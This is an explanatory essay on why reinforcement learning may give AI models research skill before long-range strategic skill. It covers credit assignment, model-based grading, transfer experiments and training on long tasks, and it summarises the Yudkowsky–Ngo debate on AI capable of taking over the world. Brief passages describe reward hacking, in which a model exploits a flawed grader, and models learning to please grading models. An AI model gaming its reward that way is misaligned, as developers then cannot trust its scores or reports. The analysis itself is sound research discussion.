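Even a reliable outcome doesn't show which decisions caused it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The formula above gives each attempt a single advantage, and training applies it to every token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes this as a crude approximation that still works for short attempts. It works less well for agents, which averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt in one set of software tasks. If an agent makes one fatal mistake on turn 3 and dozens of good decisions afterwards, training discourages the good decisions as much as the mistake.

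This is particularly harmful for strategy, where some decisions may matter far more than the rest. Zhang notes that these are rare and often recognisable only in hindsight. The outcome also doesn't show whether a decision was bad or was good but made with too little information, and most current methods don't try to tell the two apart.

Zhang also proves that in some cases the record of what happened can't show whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might negotiate with equal numbers of confident and nervous people. Using cues that the record leaves out, it makes firm offers to the confident people and soft offers to the nervous ones, and closes every deal. Firm offers might work on everybody and soft offers only on nervous people, or soft offers might work on everybody and firm offers only on confident people. The record would be the same either way, so it can't show which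 kind of offer works better overall.

To compare two offers in a software environment, a developer can save its exact state, try one offer, then return to that state and try the other. This isn't possible with real negotiating partners, because they can't forget the offer they have just heard.

Researchers have found partial remedies. *Self-Credit* (2026) has the model summarise its work as it goes and cite the turns that seemed critical. The method compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives the useful ones extra weight. It beat the strongest competing methods on difficult search and research questions. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) proposes a reverse-to-forward curriculum, related to earlier robotics work that started practice close to the goal.

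*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single final result becomes less informative as tasks grow longer. Researchers respond by creating signals for the individual steps. Self-Credit fits this pattern, but it still needs a final answer that someone can mark, so it distributes feedback more sensibly without making it arrive sooner.

Training on checkable problems can still teach some planning. Zhang describes HICRA, a 2025 study that found reasoning models first learned routine procedures and later learned to plan how to break a problem down. This order fits the claim that research skill can arrive before strategic skill. But planning a mathematical solution is much simpler than pursuing a goal among rivals, and the study also shows that planning can develop without a reward designed for it.

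### Practising against other people

Training can work even when results come late and there are opponents. In the board game Go, players make many moves before they know who has won, yet reinforcement learning produced a system that plays far better than any person. But Go has exact rules, a computer can play a game quickly, and the system can practise against copies of itself.

To practise running a company, a model needs customers, suppliers and rivals. Real ones are slow and expensive, and few would agree to take part in the huge number of failed attempts that training involves. Simulated ones are fast, but a model trained on the vending-machine benchmark, for example, might learn the formula behind its customers' purchases rather than how real customers behave. Other language models could play the customers, but then the model might learn how to persuade language models rather than people.

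Toner argues that opponents also make AI's capabilities uneven. In military work an enemy tries to make the AI fail, but nobody does this when scientists use AI for research. AI would therefore suit research better than military work even if training favoured neither.

### What developers put into training

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model has already learned from text. Public code often comes with tests, documentation and a history of corrections. People usually reason about major strategic decisions in private, and those who write about them later already know how things turned out. The text therefore probably contains much better examples of programming than of strategic decisions made under uncertainty.

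Some knowledge is never written down. Toner contrasts a codebase, which a user can paste into a model, with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to know which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers a call or an email. The work isn't especially intellectual, but a model would struggle to get the necessary information.

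Developers also choose what to add to the training data. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy recalls that chess ability improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes this to a large amount of chess data that somebody at OpenAI had decided to include, though many people took it for general progress. He was repeating something he had read online. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated at least 1800, which is strong for an amateur. This doesn't establish that the games caused the improvement, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at many other things too.

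Karpathy also mentions a question that leading models were getting wrong at the time of the interview. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to drive or walk. The models recommended walking. Anybody can check that answer, so difficulty of checking doesn't explain the mistake. Karpathy tentatively explains jaggedness by suggesting that a skill improves when it is checkable and AI companies also care about it. Companies build more practice environments for code because code is worth a lot of money, and they ignore many checkable tasks that nobody would pay for.

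In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how much work it takes to teach a model a new skill. Companies hire lawyers to write realistic merger documents, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples and marking criteria. A model needs the examples because it can't learn by trial and error unless it sometimes succeeds. The industry supplying this data earns billions of dollars a year.

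Training a model in a skill is easier to justify when the task is common, because a company can train the model once and sell the skill to millions of customers. Accounting tasks resemble one another, but a plan to enter a new market depends on the company, its rivals and the year. There is demand for strategic advice because it can be very valuable, but experts can't write thousands of examples with known results as easily as they can for accounts or code.

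The strongest version of this view is that models improve mostly where the relevant training data grows. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls current progress piecemeal. He explains that once developers had used most of the open web, they had to prepare data for each field and build simulated environments for each kind of task. Dwarkesh adds that open models stay only about four months behind closed ones. He thinks this is because competitors can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy private training tricks. This evidence is indirect, since competitors can also read published research.

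Supporters of this view may hold it loosely. One writer who has worked through its consequences in detail gives only about a 20% chance that the effect it describes will seriously slow AI progress compared with well-known fast forecasts. The same writer notes that chess is a problem for the view, because models have become much better at chess since 2023 even though the number of chess games in their pretraining data probably hasn't changed much. Data seems to explain a good deal of where models are strong, but longer reasoning can improve a skill without more examples of it.

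### Cutting strategy into short pieces

Perhaps models don't need to practise whole campaigns. A campaign consists of smaller jobs, such as predicting a rival's price, finding a supplier or writing an advertisement, and a computer could check the results of many of them within a day. Forecasting offers some support for this idea, because it is a part of strategy with definite answers and plenty of questions to practise on, and AI has caught up with professionals at it.

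But doing each job well doesn't guarantee a good campaign. In Bottleneck Labs' iPhone-app trial, tests of the code would have rewarded the agent's sensible changes without penalising its decision to continue a hopeless search for a way to promote the app. Strategic skill is largely the ability to choose which jobs to do and to notice when they no longer serve the goal.

Rewarding individual steps can also favour bad plans. If training adds up the step scores, many safe, high-scoring steps can outweigh a serious error. For example, a plan with nine steps that score 0.9 and one disastrous step that scores 0.1 totals 8.2, while a sound plan with five steps that each score 0.8 totals only 4.0. Zhang describes PURE, a 2025 method that judges a plan by its worst remaining step, so the sound plan would win by 0.8 to 0.1. That rule works well for mathematics, where a single error can ruin a proof.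 But it could penalise a company's plan to lose money for a year to win customers, because the losing year would look like the worst step.

### Letting another model do the grading

A second model can grade work that no simple program can check. One method uses a rubric, a list of criteria with a number of points for each. A rubric for a business plan might give 4 points for identifying customers, 3 for realistic costs, 2 for anticipating competitors and 1 for saying when to give up. A plan that meets every criterion except anticipating competitors gets 8 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.8. The training method then compares this reward with those of the other plans in the group, as it does for mathematics.

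Another method trains a grader on comparisons. DeepSeek had one of its models pick the better answer in each pair, four times per pair. DeepSeek randomised the order of the answers, because a model can favour an answer for its position. It kept only the pairs with a clear winner, and balanced the lengths of the winning and losing answers so that the grader wouldn't learn to prefer long ones. It then trained the grader, called a reward model, on 66,000 pairs to give any answer a score.

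During the final stage of training, which included this reward model, DeepSeek-R1's scores on the two tests of open-ended requests rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME score rose by less than 2 points. Model-based grading can therefore improve abilities that automatic checks hardly affect. But language models also grade those two tests, so some of the gain may come from learning what language models rate highly. Chen and colleagues warn that, on long tasks in general, a model can score better without becoming more capable if training and testing measure progress in the same mistaken way.

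DeepSeek also used the reward model in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to get a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The group-relative formula makes this worse. If 15 legitimate attempts score 0 and one attempt scores 1 by exploiting a flaw in the grader, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, so training reinforces it as strongly as it would a rare insight with the same score.

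Zhang reports that Wei and colleagues (2025) used automatic checks for steps such as running code and a model's judgment for steps such as planning, and that this worked better than either method alone. A model can also grade its own steps, which removes the need for a separate grader, but Zhang warns that it may systematically overrate them. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests this risk is serious.

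Karpathy is more optimistic. He thinks almost everything can become checkable to some extent, and suggests having a council of models judge writing. A council would reduce errors that the judges make independently. If each of five judges is wrong 20% of the time, a majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if they are all wrong about the same cases, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. Training would then push the model towards those cases.

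Strategy is harder to grade than writing because a grader can't tell whether a plan will work just by reading it. Reading an essay is enough to tell that it is dull. A grader can tell that a business plan discusses competitors, but not whether they will behave as the plan predicts. Training against such a grader could easily produce plans that are persuasive rather than successful. To check how well a grader judges strategy, a developer would have to compare its marks with real outcomes, which take months or years to arrive. Historical cases would be quicker, but a grader has often already read how they ended.

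## Whether hard research and strategy rest on the same abilities

Developers can't easily train a model on month-long campaigns, but perhaps they don't have to. If mathematics and experiments draw on the same abilities as strategy, training on checkable research problems will also improve strategic skill, which then won't lag far behind research skill. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Before ChatGPT existed, AI safety researchers were already arguing about how much transfer to expect, and several teams have since measured it in small models.

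### The argument that they do

*Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* is a written conversation from September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discussed whether an AI could make breakthroughs in safety research before it became able to take over the world. Ngo thought it probably could. Yudkowsky thought that almost everyone overestimates how far apart the two abilities are.

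Yudkowsky pointed out that even pure mathematics involves goals, since mathematicians prove smaller theorems on the way to the one they want. Experimental scientists must also form hypotheses about the real world and search for an experiment whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. For example, a gardener testing a fertiliser on two beds predicts that unequal sunlight would spoil the comparison, so she chooses beds that get the same light. She would use much the same method to outlast a rival market stall, imagining several actions, predicting where each would lead, and picking the best.

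Yudkowsky expects an AI that is good enough at hard research to be close to dangerous strategic ability. He compared it to a system that drives red cars, which could also drive blue ones without being trained on them, because the paint has nothing to do with driving. A developer could train the system to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the skill to drive them.

Yudkowsky thinks hard research and strategy rest on the same abilities, although they may differ in more than surface details. He argues that a hard problem contains many smaller ones. Training could produce a separate trick for each, but it will probably produce one coherent method that works for all of them first. He also points to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who made better stone handaxes and outwitted one another, and the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants, although no ancestor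 had benefited from one.

Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation, made a similar case the following year in *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022). He describes good capabilities as an "attractor well", meaning that an AI learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many kinds of training, much as people learn the same arithmetic whether they count apples or coins. He expects some AI eventually to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and he calls this moment a "sharp left turn". Most of his post is about a further claim, that an AI's good behaviour won't spread as far as its abilities. If he is right about the abilities, research skill and strategic skill should arrive at nearly the same time.

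Soares says that he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it. His evidence is again the human species, which is only one case.

In his notes on the dialogue, Soares explains that a plan can defeat itself, for example by trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. A plan that reliably makes someone rich has to avoid such waste and include ways to correct course when something goes wrong. These are features of the plan, whoever wrote it. A person who follows an AI's excellent plan is therefore using the AI's strategy, even if the AI never acts and wants nothing.

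Yudkowsky applied the same thought to a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. He granted that it might be somewhat safer than an AI that acts, but its user could describe the real world as the hypothetical. The planner would then produce a plan for the real world without any change to its internal workings. This is a good argument that the ability to plan is close to the ability to act strategically, but it doesn't show that an AI needs such powerful planning to do research.

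Yudkowsky was describing what happens by default, with the methods developers are likely to discover first, not claiming that research and strategy are impossible to separate. He also made an exception for formal proofs. He thought a system might prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by memorising a great many shallow patterns and searching widely, without any general ability to plan. The famous proofs of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against him. An AI that designed excellent experiments and chose fruitful research directions, yet remained hopeless at strategy, would be much stronger evidence, but models are still weak at those parts of research.

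### The reply

Ngo did not dispute that research involves planning, but he thought an AI could have a little planning ability without having a lot, depending on its training. Proving theorems, for example, requires much less long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods than running a company does.

Ngo imagined that an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might understand the data extremely well but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had never rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky replied that a language model called Transformer-XL had, as he remembered it, trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by this tenfold stretch, but Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one. For an agent trained on eight-hour tasks, a tenfold stretch means about two working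 weeks, which would leave a large gap between its research and strategic abilities. A hundredfold stretch means nearly five months, which might leave hardly any gap.

Ngo's example is now partly out of date, since the leading models can keep to a clear goal through a simulated year of running a vending machine. But the agents in Kapoor and colleagues' six-day research projects failed to change their approach when they needed to. Keeping to a simple goal seems to have been easier to achieve than knowing when and how to revise a plan.

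Ngo also thinks the human example is misleading. People evolved among rivals in a harsh environment, which rewarded seeking power, but evolution hardly selected them for science. Genes also carry little knowledge about the world, so every child has to learn most of it again, which favours a very general ability to learn. Neither condition applies to an AI that developers train mainly on research. Ngo concludes that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

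Yudkowsky agreed with much of this but thought Ngo would still overestimate the gap, because Ngo didn't know what the two abilities have in common. Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead people in the other direction, since people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky accepted this and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Both biases are plausible, so we can't use either to decide which abilities belong together.

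History is a little more helpful. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, Ngo begins by observing that AIs solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less general ability than people had expected them to need. This supports his view, although chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, described how research might work without a master planner. He expected early transformative AI systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large collaborative projects that would involve many people at first and become more automated over time. He also expected AI to help by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes, well before it could double the pace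 of AI research. Four years later, OpenAI and Anthropic were working much as he had described.

Christiano is less sure that research skill will come first. He thinks that if AIs had a human mix of abilities, they would surpass people at research and at persuasion at about the same time, and either could happen first. But he gives several reasons to expect research to lead. Developers train AIs mainly for research, build tools for it, and can have many AIs work on it together, whereas manipulation often involves a single AI trying to win a debate. Evolution also prepared people much better for persuasion than for research, so people may be easier to beat at research, though he holds this view "very weakly". Persuasion is only one part of strategy. Christiano also states most of his disagreements without arguing for them.

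### Where the two sides part

The argument that research and strategy rest on the same abilities has four premises:

1. Hard research requires an AI to set subgoals, predict consequences and search for plans that work.
2. Long-range strategy requires the same operations.
3. Training that makes an AI good enough at research will usually produce one general version of these operations instead of a separate version for each subject.
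4. An AI with the general version can apply it to its own situation with little further training.

If all four are true, strategic skill arrives with research skill or soon afterwards. The reply can also be put as four premises:

1. People can divide even transformative research into short tasks and direct the work.
2. Training with quick feedback can make AIs superb at short tasks.
3. Strategy also requires abilities that short tasks do not, such as keeping a goal for months while revising the plan.
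4. Practice on short tasks improves those further abilities only slowly.

If these are true, research skill can arrive well before strategic skill.

Ngo accepts that research involves subgoals, and Yudkowsky accepts that shallow methods can make some progress. They disagree about how general a planning ability AIs learn from training, and therefore about how much an AI's long-range strategy improves with practice on short tasks.

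They also disagree about whether short tasks are enough for the research that matters most. Yudkowsky could not think of any way to prevent a catastrophe using only theorem-proving, or only the analysis of data that others had collected. Ngo and Christiano hope that more modest help, with people in charge, would together achieve a great deal. How much long-range planning an AI needs depends heavily on how closely it is supervised. An AI that receives a new task from a person every few hours needs little, while an AI that runs a laboratory alone needs it constantly. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate that Soares started, partly attributes a closely related disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI would be.

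Experiments can't easily show whether modest help would add up to enough. But they can test how far abilities spread, by training a model on one subject and measuring how its performance on others changes.

### Training on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with about 14 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other two learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. One of these imitated solutions with long chains of reasoning, and the other imitated solutions without them.

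| Test (% correct) | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

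After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model was 15 points better at science and 11 points better at programming. Imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 public models and again found better transfer after reinforcement learning than after imitation. Leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so those results are more relevant to their models than the imitation results.

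The planning result is weaker evidence than it looks that research and strategy share abilities. On ACPBench, which tests reasoning about actions and plans, the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4% without any training on planning. But the copy trained to imitate solutions without long reasoning scored highest, at 69.3%, although it had gained less than 5 points in mathematics. Better mathematics therefore can't explain most of the improvement. A likelier explanation is that the original model often failed to answer in the form the test required, and that all three kinds of training fixed this.

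The planning score also distorts the paper's summary measure, the transferability index. To calculate it, Huan and colleagues first find the relative gain on each test, which is the change in score divided by the original score. The index is then

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

An index of 100 means that the other tests improved as much as mathematics did, in relative terms. The paper gives 79.6 for reinforcement learning across the science, programming, planning and medical tests, but most of that comes from planning, where the score grew more than sixfold. Without planning, the index is about 15. The copy that barely improved at mathematics has an index of 741.5 because the formula divides by the mathematics gain.

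Huan and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation. They took each token that a trained model wrote and checked how highly the original model would have ranked it. On a word puzzle, the ranking had changed for 15 tokens after reinforcement learning and for 390 after imitation. Reinforcement learning mainly affected words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation changed many words unrelated to the task.

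This result can support either side. Better habits of argument could help with almost any subject, as Yudkowsky's view suggests. But some of what looks like transfer is only the model keeping skills it already had. Its score for following instructions, for instance, hardly changed. An AI could likewise keep its strategic skill while learning mathematics without improving it.

### Training on six kinds of problem

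Mathematics might be an unusual case, so it helps to compare several subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected problems with checkable answers in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means working out a program's output or input without running it. For each area, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a model on 3,000 examples, and they trained one more copy on all 18,000. They did this with both a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model.

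Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when a model had trained on something else. Scores on logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only after training on the same kind of problem. Training in other areas readily raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests, but it helped much less on competition mathematics and harder programming problems, and hardly at all on the hardest tests. The results were very similar for both sizes of model.

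Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains the difference. The models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and almost any reinforcement learning could draw this knowledge out. Other researchers have improved models' mathematics scores with random or incorrect rewards, which can't have taught them any mathematics. If this explanation is right, an improvement in mathematics after training on tables doesn't show that the two depend on the same ability, because the training may only have led the model to use what it already knew.

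Strategy is probably more like the logic puzzles, since good examples of it are also scarce in pretraining text. If so, training on research would improve strategy less than it improves science or code. The comparison is loose, though, because a logic puzzle takes minutes, has one right answer and involves no opponent.

Cheng and colleagues also compared finished models. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, whose developers had concentrated on mathematics, correctly answered 47.5% of the problems on the AIME 2024 exam, against 34.9% for their own 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on all six areas. On logic puzzles that involve combining clues about who lives where, the mathematics model scored 0.5% and theirs scored 45.2%. At first sight, this is strong evidence that a model can be good at one kind of hard reasoning without being good at another.

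But the puzzle test gives credit for partly correct answers, so the mathematics model's near-zero score suggests it gave no usable answers at all. The other model had trained on this type of puzzle and had learned the expected answer format. The two models also differed in the amount and content of their training. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in ability, but the figures can't show how much.

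Another of their experiments suggests that transfer may weaken as the training problems get harder. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either a mixture of easy and hard mathematics or mostly hard mathematics. Training on mostly hard problems led to a higher AIME score (21.7%, compared with 15.8% for the mixture) but a lower score on HumanEval, a test of basic programming (73.1%, compared with 82.3%). Effects on harder tests in other areas were small or positive. More progress in mathematics can therefore come with less benefit elsewhere, although the comparison doesn't include the model before this training, so it doesn't show whether hard mathematics made it worse at programming. If the same thing happens in large models, it matters because leading developers now train on extremely hard problems.

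### Training on games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by having them play strategy games against themselves, then tested them on mathematics and science. The games were tic-tac-toe, a very small form of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation. In each game, one player's gain was the other's loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

A model received its reward only when a game ended: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Some games favour one side, so the method keeps a running average b of the rewards for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, it updates the average and calculates an advantage A:

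b ← α × b + (1 − α) × R

A = R − b

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an average of about 0.5. A win then has an advantage of 0.5 and a loss has one of −1.5, so an unexpected loss affects the model's training more than an expected win. Without separate averages, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps, and their improvement on other tasks disappeared.

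With them, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Its AIME 2024 score doubled, from 9.6% to 19.7%. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained another copy to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. That copy averaged 39.7%, so about half of the improvement was possible without self-play.

This is good evidence that practice at games can improve a model's mathematics scores, but the games may not have done so by teaching strategy. A copy that played only Kuhn Poker reached 43.4%, nearly the full improvement. The standard game uses three cards, and mastering it seems unlikely to teach much that helps with competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that the models picked up habits such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values. These habits are useful in mathematics but are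 only a small part of running a company or a political campaign.

The improvement also varied a lot between models. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 10.1 points and Octothinker-8B-Base gained 8.0, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0. The Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may have had fewer basic habits left to learn. Cheng and colleagues note that Qwen models also respond unusually well to uninformative rewards. But a Qwen model that had already trained on reasoning problems also improved through games, so learning to answer questions properly probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

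Mathematics may not help much with strategy, even if games teach real strategy and strategy helps with mathematics. Suppose mathematics requires careful reasoning, while negotiation requires both careful reasoning and an understanding of the other person. In a simple model, if a is the chance that the reasoning is good enough and m is the chance that the understanding is good enough, the chance of success is a in mathematics and a × m in negotiation. The figures below are invented.

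| | Reasoning (a) | Understanding others (m) | Success in mathematics | Success in negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% | 10% |
| After training on games | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| After training on mathematics | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90% | 18% |

In this example, training on games improves mathematics and training on mathematics improves negotiation, so mathematics and negotiation clearly share an ability. Yet an AI trained on mathematics would excel at it and still fail at more than four negotiations in five. The ordering claim can therefore be true even if research and strategy have a lot in common, as long as strategy also depends on something that research training doesn't supply.

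Liu and colleagues' result could still shorten the lag by changing how developers train models. If a model gets better at mathematics by playing games against copies of itself, developers who care only about mathematics have a reason to train it on games, which may also make it a better strategist.

### From small models to the leading ones

The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as GPT-3. Some of the training was also brief. The game experiment used 51,200 samples (400 steps of 128 each), about 1% of the scored attempts DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

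Small models are a poor test of Yudkowsky's claim, because he expects general planning to appear only when problems become too hard for shallow tricks. A 7-billion-parameter model that learns mathematics without getting better at logic puzzles may be too weak to have found a general method. Cheng and colleagues found similar results at two model sizes, which counts slightly against this explanation, but both models are small by current standards. They also saw a hint that size helps. On the logic puzzles, the smaller trained model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once stopped rising after about 32 attempts, while the larger one's was still rising at the end of the test.

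Other differences could make transfer weaker in the leading models. Several of the largest improvements in these experiments probably came from models learning to answer in the required form, or to use knowledge they already had. The leading models learned both long ago, so their gains from another year of mathematics training may be more specialised.

The tests leave out most of what makes strategy long-range. All three studies mainly used questions that a model answers in a single response. Even ACPBench, the planning test, consists of written questions about plans and does not require a model to carry one out for months while other people react. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that careful reasoning often spreads from one short task to another, to a limited and uneven extent, but almost none about whether research training teaches a model to keep, revise and defend a long-term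 plan.

The leading models have become much better at forecasting, unfamiliar games and mathematics over the same period, which is what shared abilities would produce. But developers may also have trained them directly on forecasting and games. Outsiders can't separate the two causes, so this progress doesn't establish whether research and strategy rest on the same abilities.

A developer could test whether training in mathematics and code also improves strategy. It would give one copy of a strong model a large amount of extra training in those subjects and another copy an equal amount of training on routine questions. Both copies would then run long business simulations and play against opponents who adapt. The second copy's results would indicate how much of any improvement came simply from more practice at answering. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would test whether general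 planning appears suddenly, as Soares expects, or grows gradually.

The result would provide a lot of evidence about how long research skill could stay ahead of strategic skill. If strategic skill improved only through transfer, weak transfer could make the strategic time horizon take twice as long to double as the research horizon, a difference that tripled the lag in the earlier example. Direct training on strategy would shorten the lag.

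## Whether further training will even out the profile

If training on mathematics and code does little for strategy, strategic skill will depend mostly on how much developers train it directly. They have commercial reasons to do so, and in 2026 several published methods for training models on long projects and on managing other agents. Most of this training still uses tasks with definite answers, so some gaps are closing much faster than others.

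### The demand for agents that need less supervision

In September 2026 OpenAI launched a service for building agents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says that useful agents need to coordinate sub-agents and run reliably for days.

Anthropic's own staff have a similar need. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by August interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise, than they used to. This shortage of judgment gives Anthropic an obvious reason to train models in it.

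But customers may not need agents with long-range strategic skill. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, points out that it is hard to divide an hour of debugging among several people, but teams nearly always divide projects that take years of work. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can do 80-hour tasks might complete a project of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Dividing a six-month project into sufficiently separate tasks might itself take two months.

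If this approach works, developers will have less reason to train strategic skill in a single agent. But the gap between research skill and strategic skill will be less reassuring, since a group of agents could pursue a harmful long-term goal in the same way.

### Training on longer tasks

DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. Alibaba has since trained its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship model to build whole software projects from written descriptions. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest attempt took at least four hours on 61% of these tasks.

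Long attempts leave processors idle while the last few finish. They also make scores less informative if every attempt that runs out of time counts as a complete failure. Alibaba's system moves processors between running attempts and training the model, and it gives unfinished projects credit for the parts that work. Over 48 training steps (about 75 hours), the model's score on a benchmark of such projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

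At that rate, a developer could run about 5,600 training steps a year. A step can take less time than an attempt because the system starts new attempts before it finishes learning from the old ones. This makes tasks of several hours practical but doesn't speed up a month-long campaign.

Most training also resets the environment after each task, while an agent at work carries on from one job to the next. Romain Froger and colleagues found that agents were less reliable in sessions that never reset, according to Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. Training on sequences of tasks made the agents more reliable, including in settings they hadn't practised in. Working through such a sequence is closer to strategy than a single long programming job is, because an early mistake can affect later work.

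Developers are also extending reinforcement learning to work that no simple program can check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes training an open model on professional tasks such as writing legal chronologies and reports for investors. The model improved on all six benchmarks of such work, by 4.1 points on average. It also beat Claude Fable 5 on the company's own tests, at a cost of $0.13 per task compared with $8.19 for Fable 5, although those tests may resemble its training. The result suggests that training can improve judgment about documents, but it is weaker evidence about strategy, because a grader can assess a legal chronology as soon as the model finishes it.

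Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that it is working on the same problems. One, *Research Engineer, RL Scaling Science*, describes a team that studies how reinforcement learning behaves as models, computing power and task length grow. Another, *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, states that much knowledge work requires training on real organisational data and workflows. The advertisements don't show how well any of this works.

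### Training a model to manage other agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives an unusually detailed account of how to train an AI manager. One model acts as an orchestrator, which divides a job among sub-agents and combines their results. The sub-agents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. Moonshot chose this arrangement because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the orchestrator planned badly or a sub-agent did its part badly.

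The orchestrator's reward is

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures how good the final result is, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it when they complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

Suppose, using invented figures, that λ₁ starts at 0.2 and λ₂ at 0.3, and that the orchestrator scores 0.6 when it works alone. When it delegates, the result scores only 0.5, but r_parallel is 1 and r_finish is 0.9. The total reward for delegating is then 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.5 = 0.97, so the orchestrator keeps delegating. By the end of training only the result counts, and delegation has to beat 0.6. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself, and without r_finish, it can collect the r_parallel bonus by creating sub-agents that do nothing useful.

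Moonshot also limits the number of steps a job can take, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps use 30 steps of the allowance, not 52, so the orchestrator benefits from dividing work evenly. On searches for many separate pieces of information, the trained system scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster.

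This is direct training in allocating resources, which is part of strategic skill. But the jobs had definite results, and the sub-agents had no goals of their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work well together when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Strategists have to deal with rivals under those same conditions.

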